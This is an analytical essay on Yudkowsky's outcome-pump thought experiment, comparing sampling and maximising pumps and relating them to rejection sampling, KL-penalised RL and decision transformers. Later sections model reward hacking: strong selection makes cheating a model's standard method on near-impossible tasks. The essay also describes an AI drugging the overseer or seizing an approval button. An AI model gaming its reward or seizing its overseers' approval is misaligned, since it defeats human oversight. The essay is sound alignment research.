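A wish made to a maximising pump has to cover everything the user cares about, but someone using a sampling pump can leave out most things that usually turn out well. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a safe wish must contain an entire human morality therefore depends on the kind of pump.

A maximiser will sacrifice anything the wish omits for the smallest gain in something it includes. If the wish rewards only distance, a maximiser will choose to leave the mother 101 metres away with the whole street in ruins over leaving her 100 metres away with the street intact. A wish for a maximiser therefore has to include more than the values that outrank it, which one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought would be enough. On the commenter's view, someone who wants tasty ice cream should mention staying slim if that matters more to them. But even a less important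 value has to be in the wish, because the user might give up every copy of a Bach fugue to save their mother, but not to move her one metre further.

Another commenter doubted that a complete list of values would be enough. Tasty food used to be mostly healthy, but manufacturers searched a much wider range of foods for tastiness and found many tasty ones that aren't healthy. A genie that searched even more widely might satisfy every human judgement but lose something valuable that used to come with satisfying them.

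With a sampling pump, we can calculate the risk of leaving something out. Let S be the wish coming true and F the failure of some condition the user didn't mention. For a strict wish, Bayes' rule gives

P(F|S) = P(F) × P(S|F) / P(S)

If the failure of an unstated condition has nothing to do with the wish, P(S|F) equals P(S) and the pump doesn't change the risk. The Bach manuscripts, for example, are as safe with the pump on as off. The user needs to mention a condition only if it was already fairly likely to fail, or if its failure would make the wish much more likely to come true.

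### A parcel and an illness

Suppose a parcel has a 59% chance of arriving intact today and a 1% chance of arriving damaged. There is also a one-in-100-million chance that the van delivers it by crashing through the front wall. The user wishes only for the parcel to be in the house by six o'clock.

A strict pump delivers the parcel intact 98.3% of the time and damaged 1.7% of the time. A user worried about damage can add the word "undamaged" to the wish. The van comes through the wall once in 60 million wishes. If the user cares about 10,000 other things, each with a one-in-10-million chance of going wrong today, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 0.1% with the pump off. With the pump on, the bound on amplified harm keeps that chance below 0.17%.

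Now suppose that someone has a terminal illness, and the user wishes for the tumour to be gone within a month.

| Result after a month | Pump off | Wish: no tumour in the patient's body | Wish: patient alive with no tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dies and is cremated | 2% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Tumour gone, severe lasting harm | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Tumour gone, patient well | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9.1% |
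| Tumour still there | about 98% | 0% | 0% |

With the first wording, the patient nearly always dies. With the second, the patient is usually left badly hurt, perhaps by a desperate operation. Adding that the patient must be well rules out those cases too, but lowers the wish's prior probability to one in 100,000. The pump could then make some further harm up to 100,000 times as likely, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about the 10,000 other things. Most of them are unrelated to the illness and remain safe. The user still has to work out which harms tend to accompany a miraculous recovery, and few people have seen enough such recoveries to know.

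Extra conditions lower a wish's probability much less when the outcome is already likely. Adding "undamaged" only lowers the prior probability of the parcel wish from 60% to 59%. In the 20-minute fire, adding "alive" lowers it from 30% to 25% and removes the one-in-six risk that firefighters bring out a body. A commenter on the essay made this argument without the numbers, saying that as the user adds that the mother must be uninjured, of sound mind and moving slowly, good rescues eventually become much more likely than bad ones. Another commenter recommended positive conditions, such as the mother being well and within reach of her family, because each rules out many bad outcomes that the user hasn't thought of.

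A sampling pump also lets the user avoid some hard questions, such as Yudkowsky's questions about whether a frozen head is a person and how much a chimpanzee is worth. A wish made at a house fire rarely depends on either answer. One commenter noticed that the hardest questions may also matter least. Someone who wishes for a long life may not know whether they prefer 200 years with a 20% risk of a painful death or 201 years with a 21% risk, but they wouldn't mind much if the genie chose wrongly. It is easy for them to decide that they don't want to be turned into a fungal colony, and that is a mistake they would care about.

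### Three kinds of side effect

Some harms were likely even without the wish, some tend to come with the event the user wished for, and some appear only at extremes. The figures for the fire are again invented.

| Side effect | Example | Sampling reading | Maximising reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely anyway | The fire destroys the flat upstairs | About as likely as before | Depends on whether it goes with the highest score |
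| Accompanies success | A firefighter gets hurt during the rescue | More likely, in proportion to the link | Depends on whether it goes with the highest score |
| Only at extremes | The gas main explodes | Very unlikely unless the wish is rare or very steep | Expected whenever it raises the score |

Suppose the crew brings the mother out on 30% of evenings, and a firefighter gets hurt on 10% of those evenings and 2% of the others. The overall risk of injury is then 4.4% with the pump off. A strict wish raises it to about 10%, because nearly every accepted evening includes a rescue. In Yudkowsky's essay, the family dog alerts a fireman and then gets run over, which is another harm of this kind.

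People suffer such harms without any pump. A commenter on the essay knew some young merchants who worked for years to revive their shopping district. They got better lighting, landscaping and a fountain, but then their landlords raised the rents and they had to leave. A sampling pump set to produce a thriving district would probably produce higher rents too.

One commenter gave an extreme example of harm in which a military plane fails nearby and its nuclear weapon goes off, which would certainly move the mother. Another replied that very few possible events start small and have enormous effects, and that the pump also makes harmless events more likely. That reply is correct for an ordinary wish, but a maximiser would choose the bomb if it moved her furthest.

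Someone else suggested that human requests carry an unspoken condition that other things stay equal, and proposed letting the pump remove only about the mother's weight in material from the building. This would rule out the explosion, but also most ordinary fires, which turn far more material than that into smoke. A sampling pump doesn't need this rule for a common wish, because the baseline already keeps most other things ordinary.

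### Other people's luck

The pump can also change the odds of events that seem unrelated to the wish, including events that happen before it comes true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pan of oil catches fire two streets away in the first minute after the user presses Enter. That fire would bring a fire engine into the neighbourhood and raise the mother's chance of getting out from about 30% to 90%. Among the accepted evenings, the chance of the second fire is 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 3%, so the pump has tripled another family's risk of a fire.

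Other strangers also benefit from the pump. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a car crash across town, which would call the nearest fire engine away and cut the mother's chance of rescue to 10%. With the pump on, the probability of the crash falls to 6.7%. This is because the pump discards a larger share of the evenings with a crash than of those without one, not because her rescue prevents the crash.

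If the pump selects among whole histories, instead of rewinding only to the moment the user pressed Enter, it could even change how likely the cause of the original fire was.

### Wishing for one's own approval

Several commenters on the essay proposed using the user's brain as part of the pump, since it already contains all of the user's judgements. One would keep only the regret button and reverse its default, so that the pump resets unless a satisfied user enters a long password. Another would require a note in the user's own writing, delivered within a year, saying that the result was good enough and stating its value in dollars.

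A password is short, but requiring the user to enter it makes the pump select outcomes using judgements that the user could never have written down. It also deals with the falling beam in Yudkowsky's story, because a dead user can't enter the password, so the pump resets.

The method is only as good as the connection between approval and a good result. This table compares an ordinary fire with one in which the mother has almost no chance. The figures are invented and assume that the user never enters the password for any other reason.

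| Why the user enters the password | Ordinary fire, each run | Ordinary fire, accepted | Hopeless fire, each run | Hopeless fire, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother is well | 20% | 95.2% | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| She seems well but will die of smoke damage | 1% | 4.8% | 1 in 20 billion | 0.005% |
| Someone forces the user | 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 1 in a million | 98.9% |
| The user is confused | 1 in 100 million | 0.000005% | 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |

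The main danger at the ordinary fire is an honest mistake, while at the hopeless one the pump will almost certainly produce a gunman. A longer password wouldn't help in either case, because the user knows it, and extra length only protects against someone hitting the right keys by accident.

The commenter who raised the possibility of a gunman also proposed limiting how improbable a result the pump can force, by adding a random source that sometimes stops it. Suppose the source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the pump on each run, regardless of the outcome. At the ordinary fire, it would interrupt only about one wish in 2,000. At the hopeless fire, it would stop the pump before the wish was granted 99% of the time, cutting the chance of a gunman to about 1%.

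Waiting a year for a note would reveal the smoke damage, but it would also give the user more time to change their mind and others more time to forge the note. The commenter tried to prevent forgery by requiring the writer to have the user's DNA and a body continuous with theirs. Someone replied that the genie could take over the user's body. A sampling pump is unlikely to do anything so strange for a common wish, but a user who wrote the note because of ordinary persuasion or threats would also pass the DNA test. A future function that favoured a higher dollar value would also favour inflation.

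Requiring the user to approve without coercion doesn't help much. As another commenter pointed out, defining coercion is an enormous task, since the definition might have to include extremely persuasive arguments that the user doesn't want their mother to live. A maximiser that scored the strength of the user's approval would probably find whatever the definition missed. With either kind of pump, the user also can't disapprove of harms they never learn about, such as the fire two streets away.

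### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky added his May 2024 note because people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected even superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He called this false and wrote that the essay concerns the algorithmic complexity of those values, which affects how much information has to go into a machine's goals. A machine could know all of that information and still have different goals.

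When a commenter argued that language models had made the essay look dated, Yudkowsky replied that specifying a machine's preferences might take "13,333 bits or whatever". He thought the problem would be much the same for any number between a hundred and a billion. He added that the essay did not rule out supplying the information by something as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

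The length of a wish does not determine how improbable it is. "No tumour" is short but very unlikely to come true, while a wish to avoid a thousand pages of listed disasters today is long but will probably come true without help. Yudkowsky's number measures length, but how much a sampling pump can amplify harm depends on the wish's improbability.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, had made a different criticism. He agreed that MIRI never expected AI to fail to understand human values, but argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to build an explicit function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person. The function's judgements would be visible, whereas a system that only understands values might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was already close to being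 such a function. He considered ordinary human judgement a fair standard because the outcome pump essay refers to the judgements the user would make.

In the comments under the essay, Barnett explained that such a judge would make the problem smaller because an AI would only have to care about maximising the function. A reference to the function is short, however complicated the function is.

Yudkowsky answered that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches but wouldn't reduce the amount of information that has to get into the machine's preferences. He added that nobody knew how to point an AI at any chosen goal. The judge would also have to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, an AI might discover it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it and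 other tools can help with the checking. He said he was disputing how people had used the essay in a larger argument about AI, not the essay itself.

Another participant compared the judge to a program that scores genomes. Suppose growing good meat from cells in a vat requires about 500 genetic changes. The program gives a short description of the target, but someone still needs a way to make the changes, because the cells won't acquire them by themselves. Someone replied that this comparison assumes nobody can steer an AI using what it knows, even though researchers now have several plausible plans for doing so.

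The outcome pump can already select for any signal its sensors can read, so a good judge would let the user replace a long wish with "the judge approves". The password does this with a human judge. One commenter noted that asking people would be at least as transparent as asking a language model, whose main advantage is giving many ratings quickly and cheaply.

A sampling pump doesn't need a perfect judge when the wish is a common one. Suppose the judge approves every live rescue in the 20-minute fire and wrongly approves one bad evening in 1,000. Only 0.3% of the accepted evenings will be mistakes. For rare wishes, the judge's errors cause the same trouble as sensor errors. A maximiser is more dangerous because it selects the outcome with the highest rating, and a single gross error by the judge could give a bad outcome that rating.

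Judging an outcome is also easier than bringing it about. *Is "hidden complexity of wishes problem" solved?*, a question posted on LessWrong in January 2025, noted that language models could already suggest sensible ways to save someone from a burning house. The post treated this as possible evidence of progress but not as a solution, because no robot could yet carry out the rescue as safely as a human firefighter.

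Barnett and others replied to Yudkowsky that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as intended. Gwern's counterexample was a request for a poem that doesn't rhyme. He gave ChatGPT this request every week for about a year, and the poems nearly always rhymed, although ChatGPT could identify the rhyming words when he asked. It improved during 2024 and came to comply almost half the time.

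### Which claims need a maximiser?

Yudkowsky's claim that human values take a long message to describe doesn't depend on the pump. People also fail to notice what their wishes leave out, whatever machine grants them. A sampling pump can turn such an omission into a disaster if the bad outcome is common enough, as in the case of the cremated patient.

The essay's conclusion that "No wish is safe" follows only if the pump is a maximiser, or at least if the wish is very unlikely. The parcel wish leaves out nearly all of human morality, yet it is about as safe as waiting for the post. One commenter on the essay called the time-travel pump easy to use safely and thought Yudkowsky's warning only made sense as a parable about powerful AI. Another objected to sorting genies into safe and unsafe, saying there should be a continuum. Sampling pumps fit that description well, since their risk varies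 smoothly with the wish and the circumstances.

Even so, the user of the parcel wish relies on a great deal of morality without having to specify it. The driver brakes for children, the depot staff don't steal the contents, and a neighbour would call an ambulance after an accident. These people's values shape the baseline from which the pump draws. Firefighters' values do the same in the mother's case, because they try to bring people out alive without anyone wishing for it. If she were trapped where no rescuer could reach her, a user who wished for her to be outside would have to specify much more.

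## Do AI systems conditioned on success behave like the pump?

Some AI systems conditioned on success behave like the pump, if they can produce the whole outcome themselves and discard it when it fails. A language model can do this with a piece of text. An AI system that acts in the world usually can't, so conditioning it on success selects the actions that went with success in the past but doesn't reproduce the luck that helped them succeed.

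In a debate over whether the pump samples from an inhuman distribution, one commenter added that people could then debate how far neural networks do the same. A language model first learns to predict mostly human writing, so its baseline consists of things people might plausibly write. This is safer than the pump's baseline, which consists of what might happen in the last few minutes of a fire. As with the pump, though, the baseline protects the user only while the selection for success is mild.

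### Filtering, rewarding and asking

The simplest way to select for success is to sample an answer from a model, check it, and sample again if it fails. This procedure is an outcome pump whose condition is either met or not met. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) identify it as rejection sampling in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

A common variation is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its baseline probability. Keeping the best of 100 therefore makes a harmful answer at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as for a pump with Z = 1/100. Suppose someone could simulate the 20-minute fire many times and keep the run in which the mother ends up furthest away. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, the best of 100 runs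 would be an explosion about one time in 10,000, while the best of 10 million almost always would be. As n grows, the method changes from sampling to maximising, as the future function did when k grew.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If nothing holds this process back, the best possible model gives only the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the original model π₀:

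average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

As with the pump's own objective, the solution is a reweighted baseline, proportional to π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward. This is a graded wish with k = 1/β, so a small β gives a steep future function. Korbak and colleagues think the method succeeds because of the penalty, since optimising the reward without it degrades the text, while other methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing the settings.

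A third approach is to ask a model for success directly. Chen and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the decision transformer, in 2021. It learns from records of past behaviour, each labelled with the return, which is the total reward that followed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it runs. The user names a target return, and the model predicts the action that would usually come next in a record with that return. The system carries out the action, subtracts any reward it receives from the target, and predicts the next action using the remainder as the new target.

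### Actions without the luck

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Past players chose each action half the time, and a model has learned their behaviour perfectly.

| Payoff requested | Pump delivers | Model's action | Model's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Always the safe action | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | Always the gamble | 1 |

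Every record with a payoff of 10 contains a gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 always gambles. The pump would reset until someone gambled and won, which takes 20 runs on average. The model has only one run, and conditioning it doesn't change the odds of the gamble, so it wins one time in ten. Its user would earn five times as much on average by conditioning it on a payoff of 5.

In symbols, the pump produces action a and result x with probability

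P(a|success) × P(x|a, success)

whereas the model produces them with probability

P(a|success) × P(x|a)

A model conditioned on success can be more dangerous than the pump. Suppose a rescue robot has learned from records of fires, and every rescue that took under 30 seconds was a jump from a window that happened to end safely. If a user asks it to rescue their mother that fast, the robot jumps from a window with her, though most such jumps may be fatal. The pump would make her land safely if the wish required her to survive.

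More data doesn't solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three actions that appear equally often in the training data. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third never pays 1. A third of the records with a payoff of 1 therefore come from the second action. A model conditioned on that payoff chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many records it is trained on, although the first action would guarantee 1.

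They also proved that, with perfect learning, a model can reliably reach a goal from its data only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal reveals nothing about how the environment responded beyond what the actions already reveal. A payoff of 10 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble won.

Their method, ESPER, sorts past attempts into groups chosen so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict the environment's next response. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the example above, it would ideally label every gamble 1 and every safe action 5, so asking for 5 would produce the safe action, and no attempt would be labelled 10. The table shows the best results on three tasks, including Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random and the number puzzle 2048. The highest possible average is 1. CQL is an established method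 that estimates the value of each action.

| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

According to Paster and colleagues, earlier tests missed the weakness because the popular benchmarks were nearly deterministic. Later work confirmed it. *ACT* (2023) says these models have a "blind optimism about the dynamics" and conditions on an action's estimated advantage over the usual one instead of on the return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists luck among the fundamental limitations of conditioning on return.

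Changing what counts as success also helps. Russo describes turning graded payoffs into yes-or-no successes without favouring luck, by scaling the payoffs to between zero and one and counting each attempt as a success with that probability. In the example, a payoff of 5 would count as a success half the time and a payoff of 10 always. The safe action then succeeds 50% of the time and the gamble only 10%, so a model that imitates the successes chooses the safe action five times out of six. Its average payoff rises from 3 to 4.33, whereas asking for a payoff of 10 lowered it to 1.

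The luck problem disappears for plain text. Russo points out that writing is deterministic in the relevant sense, because whichever token the model picks is added to the end of the text. A model that imitated its own successful answers exactly would therefore produce them as often as a filter would. Programmers can also get close to a real pump by running a model's code in a sealed test environment, checking the result and wiping the environment after a failure. But if success depends on how a stranger replies to an email, the model can copy the emails that worked but can't reproduce the recipients' good moods.

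### Choosing as if old habits will continue

Conditioning can also lead a model to mispredict its own future behaviour. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates this with a race in the mountains. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, then between two paths. One ridge path leads quickly to the finish and always counts as a success, while the other ends in a chasm. Both forest paths reach the finish slowly, which counts as a success three times in four.

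Suppose past runners chose at random at every fork, and half of those on the ridge succeeded, compared with three quarters of those in the forest. A model conditioned on success therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time. Once on the ridge, it would never take the path to the chasm, because nobody who took that path succeeded. The ridge would be perfectly safe for the model, but it still takes the forest more often because its probabilities at the first fork are based on runners who chose at random at the second.

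The model succeeds 85% of the time, when 100% was possible. The pump, applied to random runners, would also send 40% of them along the ridge, but it would discard every failure, so the poor first choice would never cause its user to fail.

Retraining the model on its own races removes this incoherence. A better predictor wouldn't, because the prediction is already correct for the old runners. In this example, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the ridge against the forest by 4/3, so the ridge's share rises from 40% to 47%, then 54%, and passes 99% after 18 rounds. Karwowski and Douglas proved that such retraining never lowers the average return. It also eventually leads to the best possible policy, provided that the original behaviour gave every action some chance.

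Retraining also connects the sampling and maximising readings. Karwowski and Douglas showed that, in worlds without chance, repeated rounds have the same effect as a single round with a steeper reward. In the race, n rounds of conditioning give the same choices as a pump that makes a random runner's route succeed n times in a row. The first round draws from what people already did, but after many rounds the system finds the best route and takes it nearly every time. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts to imitating success with a fresh batch of attempts after every small step, so ordinary training can be a long series of weak pumps.

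Karwowski and Douglas tested their measure of incoherence on 140 small random environments with 4 to 122 states. Incoherence was higher where the best action assuming random later choices differed from the truly best action, with a correlation of about 0.4. When they conditioned four times in a row, incoherence fell as returns rose in almost every environment, with an average correlation of 0.98. They haven't yet tested large models, but suggest training decision transformers on chess.

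### Asking for more than the data contain

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's probabilities are exact. A real model learns them from a limited number of examples, and when asked for a very rare outcome, it relies on the part of the distribution it has learned least about.

Zack M. Davis discussed the general problem in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a LessWrong post about adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to people but that a neural network gets badly wrong. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on a million points from two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 10 million new points, but its learned boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so both spheres contained points it would misclassify. Random draws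 were very unlikely to hit one, but a deliberate search could. Davis concluded that a model that is nearly always right on natural inputs isn't safe for steering an enormous search.

He also reported an optimistic argument that machines might learn human values as completely as they learn other details. Image models include nostrils when they generate faces, and language models put adjectives in the right order without anyone writing down the rule. A commenter objected that these were all cases of drawing another typical sample, where nobody would expect strange results. The exception would be conditioning on something extremely unlikely, which the commenter considered equivalent to optimisation in theory.

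Another participant doubted that the equivalence would hold for a learned model, because training does almost nothing to determine what the model does after such conditioning. The first commenter agreed that this was true in practice and gave the example of a video game in which random button presses beat the first boss less than once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) attempts. A model trained on a million random games would have no wins in its training data. Someone who could learn the full distribution and condition on winning would get a skilled player, but nobody could learn the winning part of the distribution from random games.

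The arithmetic is the same as for the pump's faulty sensors. Suppose real successes have a probability of one in a trillion, and the model mistakenly assigns a probability of one in a billion to nonsense that it labels as success. This error raises the model's average training loss by only about a billionth of a nat, far too little to notice. But if someone conditions the model on success, it will produce nonsense 99.9% of the time.

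Davis answered that optimists would point to how well conditional sampling works in practice. Image models, for example, can draw scenes that were certainly never in their training data. He agreed that this might not carry over to much more powerful AI. The image example does show that a model can fulfil some new requests, because it can often combine familiar parts.

Experiments with return-conditioned models found both harmless and harmful failures. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance can follow the requested return up to about the highest in the data and then drop sharply, by an amount that depends on the data and the model's design. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, tested whether a model could reach an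 unseen return by joining the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another. The model succeeded when the most common behaviour already led to the right junction and failed when that behaviour led away from it. The request had no effect because the model fell back on its usual behaviour.

When the requested outcome is too ambitious, the pump visibly breaks down, but a model still produces an action. That action may be ordinary, foolish or dangerous, and the user can't tell from it that the request was out of range.

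### How much protection does the KL penalty give?

The May 2025 LessWrong post *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model in modern RL?* applies the pump to modern training. It opens with the exploding building and observes that such failures seemed very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and fairly uncommon in language models. It then reviews the main training methods since 1992 and finds that the later ones increasingly limit how far each update, or the whole of training, can change the probabilities of a model's actions. The post argues that if a model has learned to bring grandma out through the front door, it generally won't blow up the building for a higher reward unless something similar has worked before.

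The post adds two cautions. A failure that has been made less likely can still happen, and the penalty limits changes in actions, while people want to limit changes in outcomes. For example, a robot that opens one gas valve changes its behaviour only slightly but has a large effect on the street.

The one substantial reply was sceptical. The commenter thought the penalty keeps a model from writing gibberish but does little to restrain its long-term plans. A model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that end by recommending reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task).

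A calculation supports part of this. Suppose β is 0.05, and the original model would cheat on a task once in 1,000 attempts. Training it to cheat every time adds a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The resulting penalty is 0.35 points, well below the full point earned for passing. If training instead pushed the model into a style where each token it wrote was ten times as likely as under the original model, the divergence would be 2.3 nats per token, and the penalty over 600 tokens would be about 69 points. The penalty therefore strongly discourages a change in style but does little to prevent a single bad decision.

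But the calculation leaves out honest success, which earns one point, the same as successful cheating. The next table applies the formula from Korbak and colleagues to invented figures for two tasks, one ordinary and one nearly impossible. The original model cheats successfully once in 1,000 attempts on both tasks. It passes the ordinary task honestly in 30% of attempts and the nearly impossible one honestly once in a million attempts.

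| β | A pass becomes more likely, relative to a failure, by | Cheating on the ordinary task | Cheating on the nearly impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 0.3% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Even very strong selection hardly increases cheating on the ordinary task, because honest passes are 300 times as common and remain so under selection. But on the nearly impossible task, stronger selection makes a rare trick the model's standard method, as in the case of the mother's 5-second deadline. If the formula is a fair guide, reward hacking should depend on task difficulty at least as much as on β.

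Real training could produce more cheating than the first column of cheating figures suggests. If cheats scored an extra 0.2 points, a β of 0.05 would multiply their odds relative to honest passes by about 55, and the model would cheat on the ordinary task about 15% of the time. A single model also trains on many tasks at once, so a habit it picks up on impossible tasks may spread to ordinary ones. But the formula describes the end point of training, and a run that stops early will have selected less strongly.

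Publicly available training code still includes the penalty, though in a simpler form. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces it from a 2019 program that kept adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. A widely used library has since removed its code for adjusting β, and another project, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Fixing β fixes the steepness but lets the departure from the baseline grow as large as the rewards justify. The 0.05 isn't directly comparable with the table, because the effect of β depends on how a program scales its rewards. Open code also can't show what the leading companies do with their strongest models.

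Some of the restraint may not need a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers. Both reached similar performance on a new task, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tended towards the solutions closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far from it.

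This fits how the pump works, since training on a model's own attempts can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. It also supports the hope expressed in the 2025 post that a model will prefer the front door if it already knows how to use it. But if every door is blocked, the closest solution that earns the reward may still be an exploding gas main.
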